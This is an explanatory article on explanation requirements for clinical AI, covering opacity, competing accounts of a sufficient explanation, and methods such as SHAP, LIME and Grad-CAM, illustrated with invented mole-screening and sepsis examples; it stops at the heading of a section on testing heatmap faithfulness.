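# Explanation requirements for clinical AI: what a sufficient explanation is and how to handle the opacity that remains

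## Clinical AI and why its workings are hard to see

Clinical artificial intelligence (clinical AI) is software that has learned from medical data to help with patient care, such as by naming a likely disease or estimating a risk. Much of it gives an answer without showing how it got there. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, and writers often call such a system a black box. Explanation requirements are legal, professional and ethical demands that someone be able to say why the software produced its output before a clinician relies on it. People disagree about how strict these demands should be, partly because they mean different things by "explanation" and partly because a system that is opaque to one person may be clear to another.

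### What appears on the screen

Most clinical AI works on images. Radiology tools made up 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). An image classifier assigns a scan or photograph to one of a few categories, and the output the clinician sees can be very short. IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for retinal damage, returns one of two messages, either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

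Some devices show a little more. DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking skin lesions, displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10, which DermaSensor's *Device Label* defines as the degree of similarity between the lesion's light recordings and those of malignant lesions in earlier studies. A score of 7 gives the doctor more information than the message alone, but it doesn't show what in this lesion resembled a cancer.

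Risk scores instead use data from the health record, such as age, blood results, past diagnoses and current drugs. The output is usually a probability, such as the chance that the patient will develop sepsis or return to hospital within 30 days, and the clinician sees it as a percentage or a coloured band beside the patient's name. Some risk scores are interpretable models, meaning they are simple enough for a person to read and follow the function that produces the output. A doctor can work out the score by adding up points on paper. Others use the same kind of network as the image classifiers, which a doctor can't work through by hand.

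Language models, a recent addition to clinical AI, are networks that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage. A doctor who types in a case history gets back a list of possible diagnoses, with reasons why each might fit. MedTech Dive, a trade news site that tracks the FDA's list, describes this kind of generative AI as increasingly popular among device developers and a challenge for regulators. Of all these outputs, a language model's looks the most like an explanation. But the network generates the reasons the same way it generates the diagnosis, word by word, so the fact that it gives reasons does not show that they played any part in producing the diagnosis.

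### A flagged mole

Take an invented case, with invented numbers. A family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's back, and the software displays one word: "refer". Suppose that 5% of the patients whose moles this doctor photographs have melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. For 1,000 such patients the results look like this:

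| | Melanoma | Harmless mole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software displays "refer" | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Software does not flag the mole | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The doctor wants to know something that neither percentage gives directly, namely how likely this patient is to have melanoma now that the flag is there. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 45 out of 235, or about 19%. In general:

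positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all tested patients who have the disease. So roughly four flags in five are false alarms, from software that catches nine melanomas in ten. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are in fact free of melanoma, is 760 out of 765, or just over 99%.

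Predictive value depends on how common melanoma is among the people tested. If the doctor used the same software at a public screening day where only 1% of people had melanoma, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 9 of every 1,000 people correctly and 198 incorrectly. The same result would then mean a 4% chance of melanoma.

The invented figures are close to real ones. In the Swedish trial behind *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2024), physicians at 36 primary care centres used a smartphone app on 253 lesions they found suspicious. Whatever the app showed, every lesion was then surgically removed or seen by a dermatologist, so the researchers could compare the app's results with the final diagnoses. At its best, the app had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 84.5%, and caught 20 of the 21 melanomas. With so few melanomas,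 the sensitivity is uncertain, since a second miss would have lowered it to about 90%.

Other studies report less favourable results. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven prospective studies, five of which tested AI on its own. The AI systems had a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% (95% confidence interval 63.6% to 94.5%) and a pooled specificity of 75.6%. Dermatologists did about as well, at 78.6% and 75.2%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high, partly because most of the studies enrolled lesions already suspected of being melanoma. The figures may therefore not apply to ordinary patients with ordinary moles.

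Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff the developer chooses. Software of this kind typically computes a number for each lesion and flags the lesion if the number exceeds the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more melanomas but sends more healthy people for tests. In PROVE-AI, a study of 603 lesions discussed in the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, researchers set the cutoff in advance, aiming to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm caught 96.8%, but its specificity was 37.4%, so it also flagged about six in ten of the other lesions. DermaSensor had an even lower specificity, 20.7%, in its main primary care trial, according to *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*. Its sensitivity was 95.5%, against 83% for the physicians.

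A graded score gives a doctor some of the information that a one-word output leaves out. DermaSensor, the company, reports in its summary of clinical evidence that 5.9% of lesions scoring 1 to 3 are malignant, compared with 18.4% of those scoring 4 to 7 and 39.6% of those scoring 8 to 10. These figures are very useful to a doctor, but they describe groups of lesions. The family doctor in the invented case can learn from them that about one flag in five is correct, but not why the device flagged this particular lesion.

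### How a network learns, and why nobody can read it

The mole software is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, often after replacing every negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the results of the first. After many layers, the network outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which the software compares with the cutoff. The weights are the network's parameters, and an image network commonly has millions of them.

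At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. The developer feeds in a batch of photographs of moles whose diagnosis is already known, and computes one number, the loss L, that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct answers. Calculus then gives the slope ∂L/∂w for each weight w: how much the loss would change if that weight alone went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

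new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. Then comes the next batch, and the next, for many thousands of rounds. When the loss has stopped falling, the developer tries the network on patients whose photographs played no part in training. This is validation, and figures such as the 90% and 80% of the mole case should come from it.

Nobody writes down a rule such as "an irregular border is suspicious". The network may well have learned to respond to irregular borders, but if so, the response is spread over a great many weights that also help produce its responses to colour, hair and the lighting in the room. A single weight of 0.0273 means nothing by itself. The developer could print out every multiplication that led from this photograph to "refer", but the printout, though complete and accurate, would be useless because no person can keep millions of sums in mind and pick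 out the ones that amount to a reason. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) likewise argues that looking inside a diagnostic system would not help doctors understand it.

### Opaque to whom?

Size is only one source of opacity. Hatherley and colleagues also list intentional concealment and technical illiteracy, and each source needs a different remedy. Concealment in medicine is largely trade secrecy. The FDA's record for DermaSensor, in the copy that Innolitics hosts, describes the algorithm that analyses the light pattern as "proprietary". A company can end concealment by publishing, and a clinician who lacks the technical background can take a course or ask someone who has it. Neither step helps with size. Even if the company published every weight of the mole network and the family doctor took a degree in machine learning, she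 would understand the network no better than its developer, who cannot read it either.

It makes little sense to call a system opaque without saying for whom. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system and distinguishes three degrees. Opacity is "shallow" when only the users don't know the reasons for a system's output and the institution that runs it could find them out. It is "standard" when the experts don't know either, and "deep" when even the experts could not possibly know. Müller is concerned with privacy in the analysis of large datasets, and it is doubtful that a mole classifier is deeply opaque. A researcher can keep such a network unchanged after training, run it on as many altered photographs as she likes, and record how its output changes. What she learns may be partial, but it is hard to say in advance how much she could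 learn this way.

Opacity can also be classified by what is hidden. Experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data led to a model's particular parameters (training opacity), or why the model in general gives the output it does for a given input (inference opacity). Hatherley and colleagues attribute training opacity to the sensitivity of training to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples, which prevents anyone from predicting the finished model from the dataset. They say inference opacity arises when a model has too many parameters for human short-term memory to hold.

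A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a model might have just two weights, one for the width of the mole and one for the patient's age. Anyone can see why it flags a wide mole on an old man. But if the developer trained it on batches in random order, stopped before the weights had settled and kept no log, nobody can say why the weight for width is 0.31 and not 0.29. That hardly matters to the doctor. She needs to know why the model gave this output for this mole, and inference opacity is what prevents her from knowing that.

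In the mole case, the developer fully faces both kinds of opacity. She knows which photographs went in and how the training program works, but she cannot say why training produced these weights or what in the picture pushed the output over the cutoff. A regulator that can demand the company's files gets past the secrecy but still cannot interpret the network. The family doctor also faces the secrecy and lacks the technical background. The patient knows even less, and depends on the doctor to learn that software was involved at all.

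Some of the information that the doctor and the patient lack is easy to supply, though. They can reasonably ask whether the training photographs included skin like this patient's, and the developer can answer despite training opacity because it has the photographs. The question matters, since 96% of the participants in PROVE-AI were White, which *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* treats as a limit on what the study can establish about other populations. A company that will not describe its data is keeping that information secret, and the complexity of neural networks does not justify doing so.

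People demanded explanations from medical software before any of these systems existed. Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s from explicit rules, so a program could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. The computer scientist William Swartout wanted programs to also justify their advice by sound medical principles. A neural network contains no such rules. What would an explanation have to do to be sufficient for the doctor who sees "refer" on her screen, and how much of what remains hidden can she, her patient and the regulator accept?

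## What counts as a sufficient explanation

Researchers in explainable medical AI do not agree on what an explanation is. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 systematic review that found 85 papers trying to define the notion but no consensus. This matters in practice because the same answer can meet one definition but not another.

Suppose the family doctor asks why the software displayed "refer". The developer might send her a printout of every multiplication the software performed on the photograph, which would be accurate but far too long to use. Or the screen might show the caption "irregular border", which is short and sounds medical but would mislead her if the border had almost no effect on this output. Or the developer might report that the software reacted to a ruler next to the mole. Dermatologists had placed rulers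 beside the moles that worried them most, so rulers and melanomas tended to appear together in the training photographs. This report would be correct, but a ruler has no medical meaning. Each of the main accounts of sufficiency has trouble with at least one of these answers.

### Following every step

The strictest account counts an explanation as sufficient only if a person can follow the whole computation from input to output. The old rule-based programs met this standard. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MYCIN, which identified the bacteria behind severe infections and could print a trace of its steps. Today, interpretable models also meet this standard, such as a risk score that a doctor adds up on paper.

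The earlier model with one weight for the mole's width and one for the patient's age shows the appeal. Let it compute

score = 0.31 × width of the mole in mm + 0.02 × age in years

and flag any score above 3.5. An 8 mm mole on a 70-year-old scores 2.48 + 1.40 = 3.88, so the model flags it. The doctor can also see that at this age any mole wider than about 6.8 mm would get a flag. If the model had a third weight for "ruler in the picture", she would notice it at once.

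For the mole network, only the printout fits the definition, and no one can follow it. Even accurate information fails to explain if the recipient cannot understand it, according to *Explainable AI in medicine*, and more accurate explanations tend to be harder to understand. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues point out that a clinician may be unable to follow even a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, if it has enough variables. Whether a person can follow a computation is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the person.

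### Linking the output to the disease

Many medical writers want a causal account that connects the output to what is going on in the patient's body. Holzinger and colleagues use the word "causability" for how well an explanation helps a human expert understand causes in a given setting. They model it on usability and judge it by whether the explanation works, how much effort it takes and how satisfied the expert is with it. They treat causability as a property of a person and explainability as a property of a system. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) proposes a scale for measuring causability.

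"Causal" can mean several things here. Holzinger and colleagues use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which look like this for a mole:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is melanoma, given that the border is irregular?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is the patient to stay well if the doctor removes the mole? The "do" marks that somebody brings x about and doesn't just observe it.
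- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): the patient kept the mole (x′) and fell ill (y′). How likely is it that he would have stayed well (y) if the doctor had removed it (x)?

Most diagnostic AI has learned only associations between images and diagnoses, and contains no causal model that an expert could compare with her own. Holzinger and colleagues accept this, and say that someone would have to define a mapping between what the AI has learned and the expert's causal model before the two could be compared.

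They also asked a pathologist to explain a diagnosis of a fatty, inflamed liver of the kind that alcohol causes. He listed about a dozen findings, including swollen cells surrounded by white blood cells. A colleague could look for each finding under the microscope and connect it to liver damage. The pathologist did not say how much weight each finding carried, and Holzinger and colleagues attribute those weights to his training and experience. So the explanations that doctors give each other consist of claims that someone else can check, but they do not meet the step-by-step standard either.

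In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) require an explanation to have consequences that an experiment could refute. An expert's approval is not enough. They take their framework from Schuhmacher and colleagues, who distinguish the physical sample from the data that an instrument derives from it. The network turns the data into a label and a heatmap, which marks the areas that most influenced the label. The explanation is a hypothesis that connects the heatmap with the sample, such as "the marked areas contain tumour". A laboratory can test it by cutting out those areas and looking for cancer mutations. Boge and Mosig admit that the pathology studies they reviewed have made little use of such tests.

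In the mole case, a surgeon would remove the mole and a pathologist would check whether the melanoma was in the area the heatmap highlighted. This is a fair test of the software, but the doctor already has her diagnosis by then, so the test helps the developer and later patients more than the current patient. A successful test would also show only that the software used the right part of the image, not why it classified that part as cancer.

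A causal story can also be wrong. Doctors used to give dopamine to protect the kidneys because it makes patients pass more urine, but randomised trials then associated it with more kidney injury and higher mortality (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). The "irregular border" caption is similarly dangerous because irregular borders are a recognised sign of melanoma, so an expert who judges the caption only by its medical content will approve it. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* warns that people can foster misplaced trust by attributing a decision to an irrelevant but acceptable feature.

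The ruler causes the opposite problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish causability from "causal validity", which concerns only whether the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction. If the developer covers the ruler and the flag disappears, the ruler report has causal validity but no causability, since rulers don't cause melanoma. Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both, but the ruler report may be the most useful answer the doctor could get, because it gives her a reason to remove the ruler and photograph the mole again.

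Boge and Mosig cite a real case of this kind, in which a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room device because pneumonia was more common among patients scanned there. But not every strange feature is an error. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes arguments that an odd correlation may turn out to be a previously unknown biomedical relationship.

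### Predicting what the software will do

Functional understanding, a more modest goal, is the ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input, without needing to know how the model works inside. Holzinger and colleagues note that researchers in explainable AI usually mean this when they speak of understanding a model. The family doctor could gain some of it by photographing the same mole in dimmer light, from further away and without the ruler, and seeing when the flag disappears. A developer could smooth the mole's border digitally, and if the software still displayed "refer", that would be good evidence against the caption.

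People often try to get functional understanding of a model from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that such explanations "must be wrong", since a perfect imitation would be identical to the original model. Critics conclude that the simpler model gives only a plausible rationalisation of a system that works quite differently.

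Philosophers reply that science routinely relies on false models. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Real molecules have size and do attract each other, but anyone who knows the law can predict that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature will roughly double its pressure. They understand something about real gases through a false description of them. This works as long as the details the law neglects make little difference to the question. The law fails near the point where the gas turns liquid because those details matter much more there. On this view the goal is understanding, and a literally true explanation is only one way to reach it. The philosopher Andrés Páez has likewise argued for "understandable" AI in place of "explainable" AI.

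The reply holds only for someone who knows where the simple model stops working. Suppose the mole network's output rises with width up to about 10 mm and then falls, because most of the very wide marks in the training photographs were harmless birthmarks. A simple model fitted to moles between 4 and 8 mm would give the rule that wider moles score higher. The doctor can rely on that rule for a 6 mm mole, but she would predict the wrong thing for a 14 mm mole and couldn't tell from the rule that it no longer applied.

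Functional understanding also doesn't tell a doctor whether a model's advice is safe for the patient. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues recount the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave people with asthma a lower risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A doctor could have learned to predict the model's output perfectly, including that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and still have sent a vulnerable patient home on its advice. She would also have needed to know that the asthma patients in the data had received intensive care.

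### A minimum that depends on the setting

Facts of that kind are central to Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues' own proposal, which is to ask how doctors and patients can understand a model's clinical implications rather than how the model works. They say an explanation need not be exhaustive, but it should cover the AI's performance, uncertainty, risk of bias and role in the decision, as well as the origin and type of its training data, which they consider almost always essential. An account of the algorithm may help, but they regard it as neither completely necessary nor sufficient. They argue that medicine already works this way in places, since doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it produced unconsciousness.

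One algorithm distinguished harmless moles from melanomas very well as long as the photographs were good. A doctor who knows this can justify disregarding the result when her photograph is blurred, and knowing the algorithm's mathematics would not change her decision. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes a similar case, in which clinicians using a sepsis tool did not need it to identify the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

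How much explanation is sufficient depends on the stakes. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues would accept less explanation for nail fungus than for a heart attack. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the arguments, reports that the available alternatives also matter to some ethicists, who would accept a less explainable system in a region with few specialists.

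These considerations can conflict. Melanoma can kill, which calls for more explanation. But the flag only leads to a specialist's examination, and Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues would accept less explanation where the output is one part of a larger assessment and a clinician decides. They give no rule for weighing one consideration against the other. Their list also consists mostly of facts about the software that are the same for every patient, so the doctor would learn about the ruler only if someone had already discovered the fault and put it on the list.

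### Knowing what the labels mean

Pierce and colleagues treat semantic transparency as non-negotiable. It means that the terms a system uses for its inputs and outputs have clear, unambiguous definitions. Such definitions are often missing. For example, a review of algorithms that predict acute kidney injury found 44 different definitions of the condition, although most of the developers claimed to follow the same international standard.

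Programmers can interpret the same definition differently. The standard includes a limit on urine output over 12 hours, and Pierce and colleagues note that programmers can read it as a limit on every single hour or as a limit of 6 ml per kg on the total. For a hypothetical 70 kg patient, the limit would be 35 ml in each hour or 420 ml in total. If he passes 30 ml an hour for eleven hours and 60 ml in the twelfth, his total is 390 ml, so he has a kidney injury under the total limit but not under the hourly one. "Weight" is also ambiguous, since it can be measured, estimated or ideal for the patient's age and sex.

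The output "refer" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the mole resembles melanomas confirmed by a pathologist, or that it resembles moles that dermatologists chose to remove. It may also cover other skin cancers. A doctor who doesn't know which meaning applies cannot say what the output is evidence for, and a heatmap will not help her. The developer can state the meaning in one sentence without examining the network's internals.

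### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues also distinguish what a doctor needs to treat her current patient from what medicine needs to treat later ones. Doctors mostly work by classifying patients into groups for which a certain treatment works. Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough for this most of the time, and that a doctor may rely on a system that is more accurate than any other tool she has. Here, they use "sufficient explanation" to mean something close to a justification for acting.

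To benefit future patients, an explanation must also identify causes, because a system that relies on associations may fail when circumstances change, for example when another hospital adopts it. Causal knowledge also shows where to intervene. Pierce and colleagues imagine a drug that completely prevents kidney injury in patients with sepsis. Predicting how many lives it would save requires knowing how much of the mortality comes from the kidney injury and how much from the sepsis itself.

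Both sides of this debate cite the history of scurvy. Pierce and colleagues point out that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors before anyone knew how it worked. Boge and Mosig stress that half a century passed before anyone acted on James Lind's trial of lemons, and that the remedy kept failing in ways nobody could explain, because boiling the juice or letting it touch copper made it useless. The discovery of vitamin C ended the dispute over the remedy. The two readings are compatible, since lemons could treat a sick sailor without an explanation, but keeping the juice effective for the next voyage required knowing what destroys it.

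The division is less clear in the clinic. Pierce and colleagues concede that accuracy justifies using a system for a whole group but cannot show when the system has failed for one patient. If a patient's photograph contains a ruler, the fault that researchers would investigate for future patients is already affecting that patient.

### Sufficient for whom, and for what

This suggests that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on who it is for and what they need it for. Nyrup and Robinson build their definition on that idea. They call a phenomenon P explainable by an explainer S to an audience A, in a context C, to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P needed for the purposes at issue in C. In their example, a man who says he understands his fridge usually means that he can keep food fresh in it, but when it breaks, he wishes for someone who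 understands it well enough to repair it.

In the mole example, P is the flag, A is the doctor, and her purpose is to decide whether to refer the patient. She needs to infer how likely melanoma is and whether a better photograph would change the result. The company can give her the information she needs for both inferences. If the purpose is to repair the software, the audience and the inferences change, and so does what counts as a sufficient explanation. Even the printout is useful to an expert witness checking whether the clinic ran the approved version of the software. The witness can run the photograph through that version and compare the sums with those on the printout.

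One objection is that this framework accepts too many explanations as sufficient. If a company's purpose is to get patients to agree, the soothing caption serves it well. Nyrup and Robinson reply that the point of explaining is to improve the audience's understanding, so misleading people is a parasitic use of explanation, as lying is a parasitic use of assertion. The caption fails because the doctor would draw false conclusions from it. However, the framework does not settle whose purposes should count. A company and a patients' group may have different purposes, and Nyrup and Robinson claim only to make that disagreement explicit.

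Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, likewise match explanations to audiences, with causal and probabilistic detail for physicians, a plain narrative for patients, and evidence of accountability and reproducibility for regulators. The table below also separates explanations by purpose. Its entries are judgements about the least that would suffice in the mole case, and the law may require more. The patient's entry for contesting follows a list by the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, which Gerdes discusses. In the consent column, the entries for everyone else cover what they need to support or check the patient's consent.

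| | Finding faults | Weighing an output | Consenting | Contesting | Assigning blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which changes to a photograph flip the output, and for which patients it is wrong | The score behind the flag, and how often such scores prove right | Which facts about the software matter to patients | The stored photograph and software version, to rerun the case | A log of known faults and of warnings to users |
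| Regulator | Error rates by skin type, camera and clinic | What "refer" means, and the evidence for its stated accuracy | Proof that the patient information is accurate and readable | Proof that users can report and overrule an output | Records of who knew of a fault, and when |
| Clinician | A list of known failures, such as blurred photographs | The predictive value for patients like hers, and whether this photograph is good enough | Enough to describe the software's role and errors in plain words | A finding she can check on the skin, or a second opinion | What the screen showed, and her reasons for following or overruling it |
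| Patient | A way to report a wrong result | That about one flag in five means melanoma | That the doctor used software, what it can miss and what the alternatives are | The data used, the risk of bias, the accuracy, the software's part in the decision, and whom to ask for a review | What went wrong, and who is answerable |
| Court | An independent expert's tests on similar photographs | What a careful doctor would have made of the flag | What the doctor told the patient and what she left out | The reasons for the decision, and whether anyone reviewed it | Which act or fault led to the harm, and who could have prevented it |

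Gerdes doubts that patients could use everything on Ploug and Holm's list, since even a patient who knows data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether a dataset is sound. The information listed for patients who want to contest an AI's output may therefore be enough only if someone helps them use it.

Few of the entries require an account of the network's inner workings. Developers and expert witnesses have to probe its behaviour, but most of the other people asking for an explanation need records, error rates or definitions, which a company can supply as easily for an opaque system as for a readable one. The clinician's entry for weighing an output is the hardest to defend. The predictive value for patients like hers applies to this patient only if his case is like theirs, and a ruler in the photograph can make it different in a way she has no reason to suspect.

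## How explanation methods work and what they leave out

The family doctor knows from the predictive value how often flags are right among patients like hers. But to find out whether something unusual in this photograph, such as a ruler, produced this flag, she needs information about a single output, which most explanation methods try to provide. Nearly all of these methods are post hoc, meaning a developer applies them to a finished model whose calculation nobody can follow. A few developers instead build a model whose own calculation serves as the explanation.

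### Dividing a risk score among a patient's findings

Risk scores are the easiest place to start because their inputs already have medical names. Suppose an invented sepsis score uses only two findings and gives these risks:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 10% | 15% |
| Low blood pressure | 20% | 45% |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies them to predictions. The patient's findings are the team, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's risk and the baseline, which is 45 − 10 = 35 percentage points for a patient with both findings. The share of finding i is

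φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of findings, the sum runs over every group S of findings that leaves out i, and v(S) is the risk when the model knows only the findings in S. The last bracket is what i adds to the group. The fraction before it makes the result an average over every order in which the findings could come in.

Two findings can be added in only two orders. If fever comes first, it adds 5 points and low blood pressure adds the other 30. If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and fever adds the other 25. Fever's average is therefore (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points and low blood pressure's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, and the screen shows these as two bars.

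The bars add up to the right total, but they don't show how the score combines the two findings. Alone, the findings add 5 and 10 points to a baseline risk of 10%, so a patient with both would have a risk of 25% if the effects simply added up. His score is 45%. The extra 20 points come from the combination, and the formula splits them equally between the findings. The doctor can't tell from the screen that more than half of the increase depends on the two findings occurring together.

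This can lead her to a wrong prediction. An additive score that gives 10% at baseline, 25% for fever alone, 30% for low blood pressure alone and 45% for both has no interaction, yet it produces the same bars. If the patient's temperature returns to normal while his blood pressure stays low, the additive score falls to 30%, as a doctor would expect from subtracting fever's 15 points, but the original score falls to 20%. Developers can compute the interaction as a separate value, but the usual display leaves it out.

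Shapley values also depend on choices that the display doesn't show. Someone has to decide how to run the model without a given finding, and software usually fills the gap with values from other patients. If those patients come from an intensive care unit where the average risk is 30%, there are only 15 points to divide and every bar changes. Innani and colleagues note that the fidelity of such methods depends on how developers define the features and sample the background patients. The number of groups S doubles with each new input and passes a billion at 31 inputs, so for most models the software only estimates the values.

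### Imitating the model near one patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a small imitation of the model that has to be right only for cases close to one patient. The software creates variants of the patient's data, runs each variant z through the original model f, and fits a simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

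The weight π(z) is large for variants that resemble the patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that such a second model learns from the first model's predictions and not from the original data, so it contains no independent evidence about the patient's disease.

For the patient with fever and low blood pressure, removing the fever lowers the risk from 45% to 20%, and removing the low blood pressure lowers it to 15%. If the software gives almost all the weight to these near neighbours, LIME reports 25 points for fever and 30 for blood pressure, where SHAP reported 15 and 20. Both calculations are correct. LIME estimates how much the risk changes if one finding goes away, while SHAP divides up the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. A doctor who sees only "fever +25"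 or "fever +15" can't tell which of these the number measures. LIME's imitation of the model also quickly becomes inaccurate for patients who differ from this one. For someone with neither finding, it predicts a risk of 45 − 25 − 30 = −10%, which is impossible.

For photographs, the software divides each image into patches and hides some of them in each variant. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital can try it on a vendor's product without seeing the weights. But a mole with a grey square over it is unlike anything in the training data, and the square itself may change the output. Innani and colleagues raise the same problem for tissue slides. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which even an expert may be unable to justify.

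### Marking the image

Researchers also call a heatmap a saliency map. The simplest version computes the slope ∂f/∂x for each pixel x, which is how much the output f would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation resembles the one used in training, except that it varies the pixels and holds the weights fixed.

Grad-CAM, which appears in many medical studies, works on a coarser scale. Late in an image network, each of many small grids records where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid Aₖ by αₖ, the average slope of the output with respect to that grid, adds the results and removes negative values:

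map = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ)

The software then enlarges the map and lays it over the photograph. For the flagged mole, the doctor might see a red patch over the lesion and nothing over the ruler, which would be somewhat reassuring if the map is faithful.

The map would still not show her which feature of the mole mattered, because the red patch could reflect a response to the border, the colour or the size. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one picture of a dog. Maps for "melanoma" and "harmless" might likewise both cover the mole. Developers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

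### Changing the input until the output flips

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. The earlier two-weight model flags scores above 3.5 and gives an 8 mm mole on a 70-year-old a score of 3.88. It would not flag the mole if the mole measured 6.7 mm or if the patient were 51. Both statements are exactly true of the model, but neither shows how it treats other patients. Which one appears on the screen depends on how the developer compares a difference in millimetres with a difference in years.

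Counterfactuals for images are harder to produce. An invisible change to many pixels can sometimes flip a network's output, and reporting that change would be accurate but useless to a doctor. Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, often by using a second network that is also opaque.

Such a counterfactual also describes the software, not the disease. "Without the fever, the score would be 20%" doesn't mean that a fever-reducing drug would lower the patient's risk of sepsis. The method can still be very useful, and Babic and colleagues suggest letting users vary the input themselves and see the new output. The family doctor does this when she moves the ruler and takes another photograph.

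### Comparing with known cases and medical concepts

Prototype models explain an output by pointing to earlier cases. During training, such a model stores typical image parts, for example from confirmed melanomas. When given a new photograph, it measures how closely the photograph resembles each stored part and adds up the weighted similarities. The doctor sees the new mole beside the stored example and can judge whether they look alike to her. But the network computes the similarity in layers she can't read, so it may match two moles because of the lighting without her knowing.

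Other models use concepts that doctors already know. A concept bottleneck model first estimates findings such as "irregular border" and "several colours", then combines them with a simple rule. The doctor can check each finding on the skin and read the rule. She still can't tell how the network recognised the border, but that matters less when she can see the border herself.

A related method, TCAV, tests whether a trained network's output is sensitive to a concept. A researcher collects images with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them, and measures whether a step in that direction raises the output. The researcher has to choose the concepts in advance, so TCAV would reveal the influence of rulers only if the researcher already suspected it.

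### Models that explain themselves

Additive interpretable models avoid the second method altogether. They compute

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

where each f is a curve that the developer can print. The curves are the calculation itself, so their fidelity is perfect.

A purely additive model could not reproduce the sepsis table, in which fever adds 5 points at normal blood pressure and 25 at low blood pressure. The developer can add a term for that pair and print it as a small table. But 30 inputs form 435 pairs, and a doctor can't keep that many tables in mind. Rudin cites research finding that people can handle about seven items at once and recommends sparse models, which use few inputs. Even a readable curve doesn't show why the data gave it that shape. For example, the pneumonia model assigned people with asthma a lower risk without showing why.

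Rudin argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy when the inputs are structured and meaningful. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct errors in the data. This makes a strong case for a readable sepsis score, but a weaker one for readable models that analyze photographs. Rudin holds that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, while Babic and colleagues warn that a general interpretability requirement would mean giving up deep learning and its benefits.

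### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

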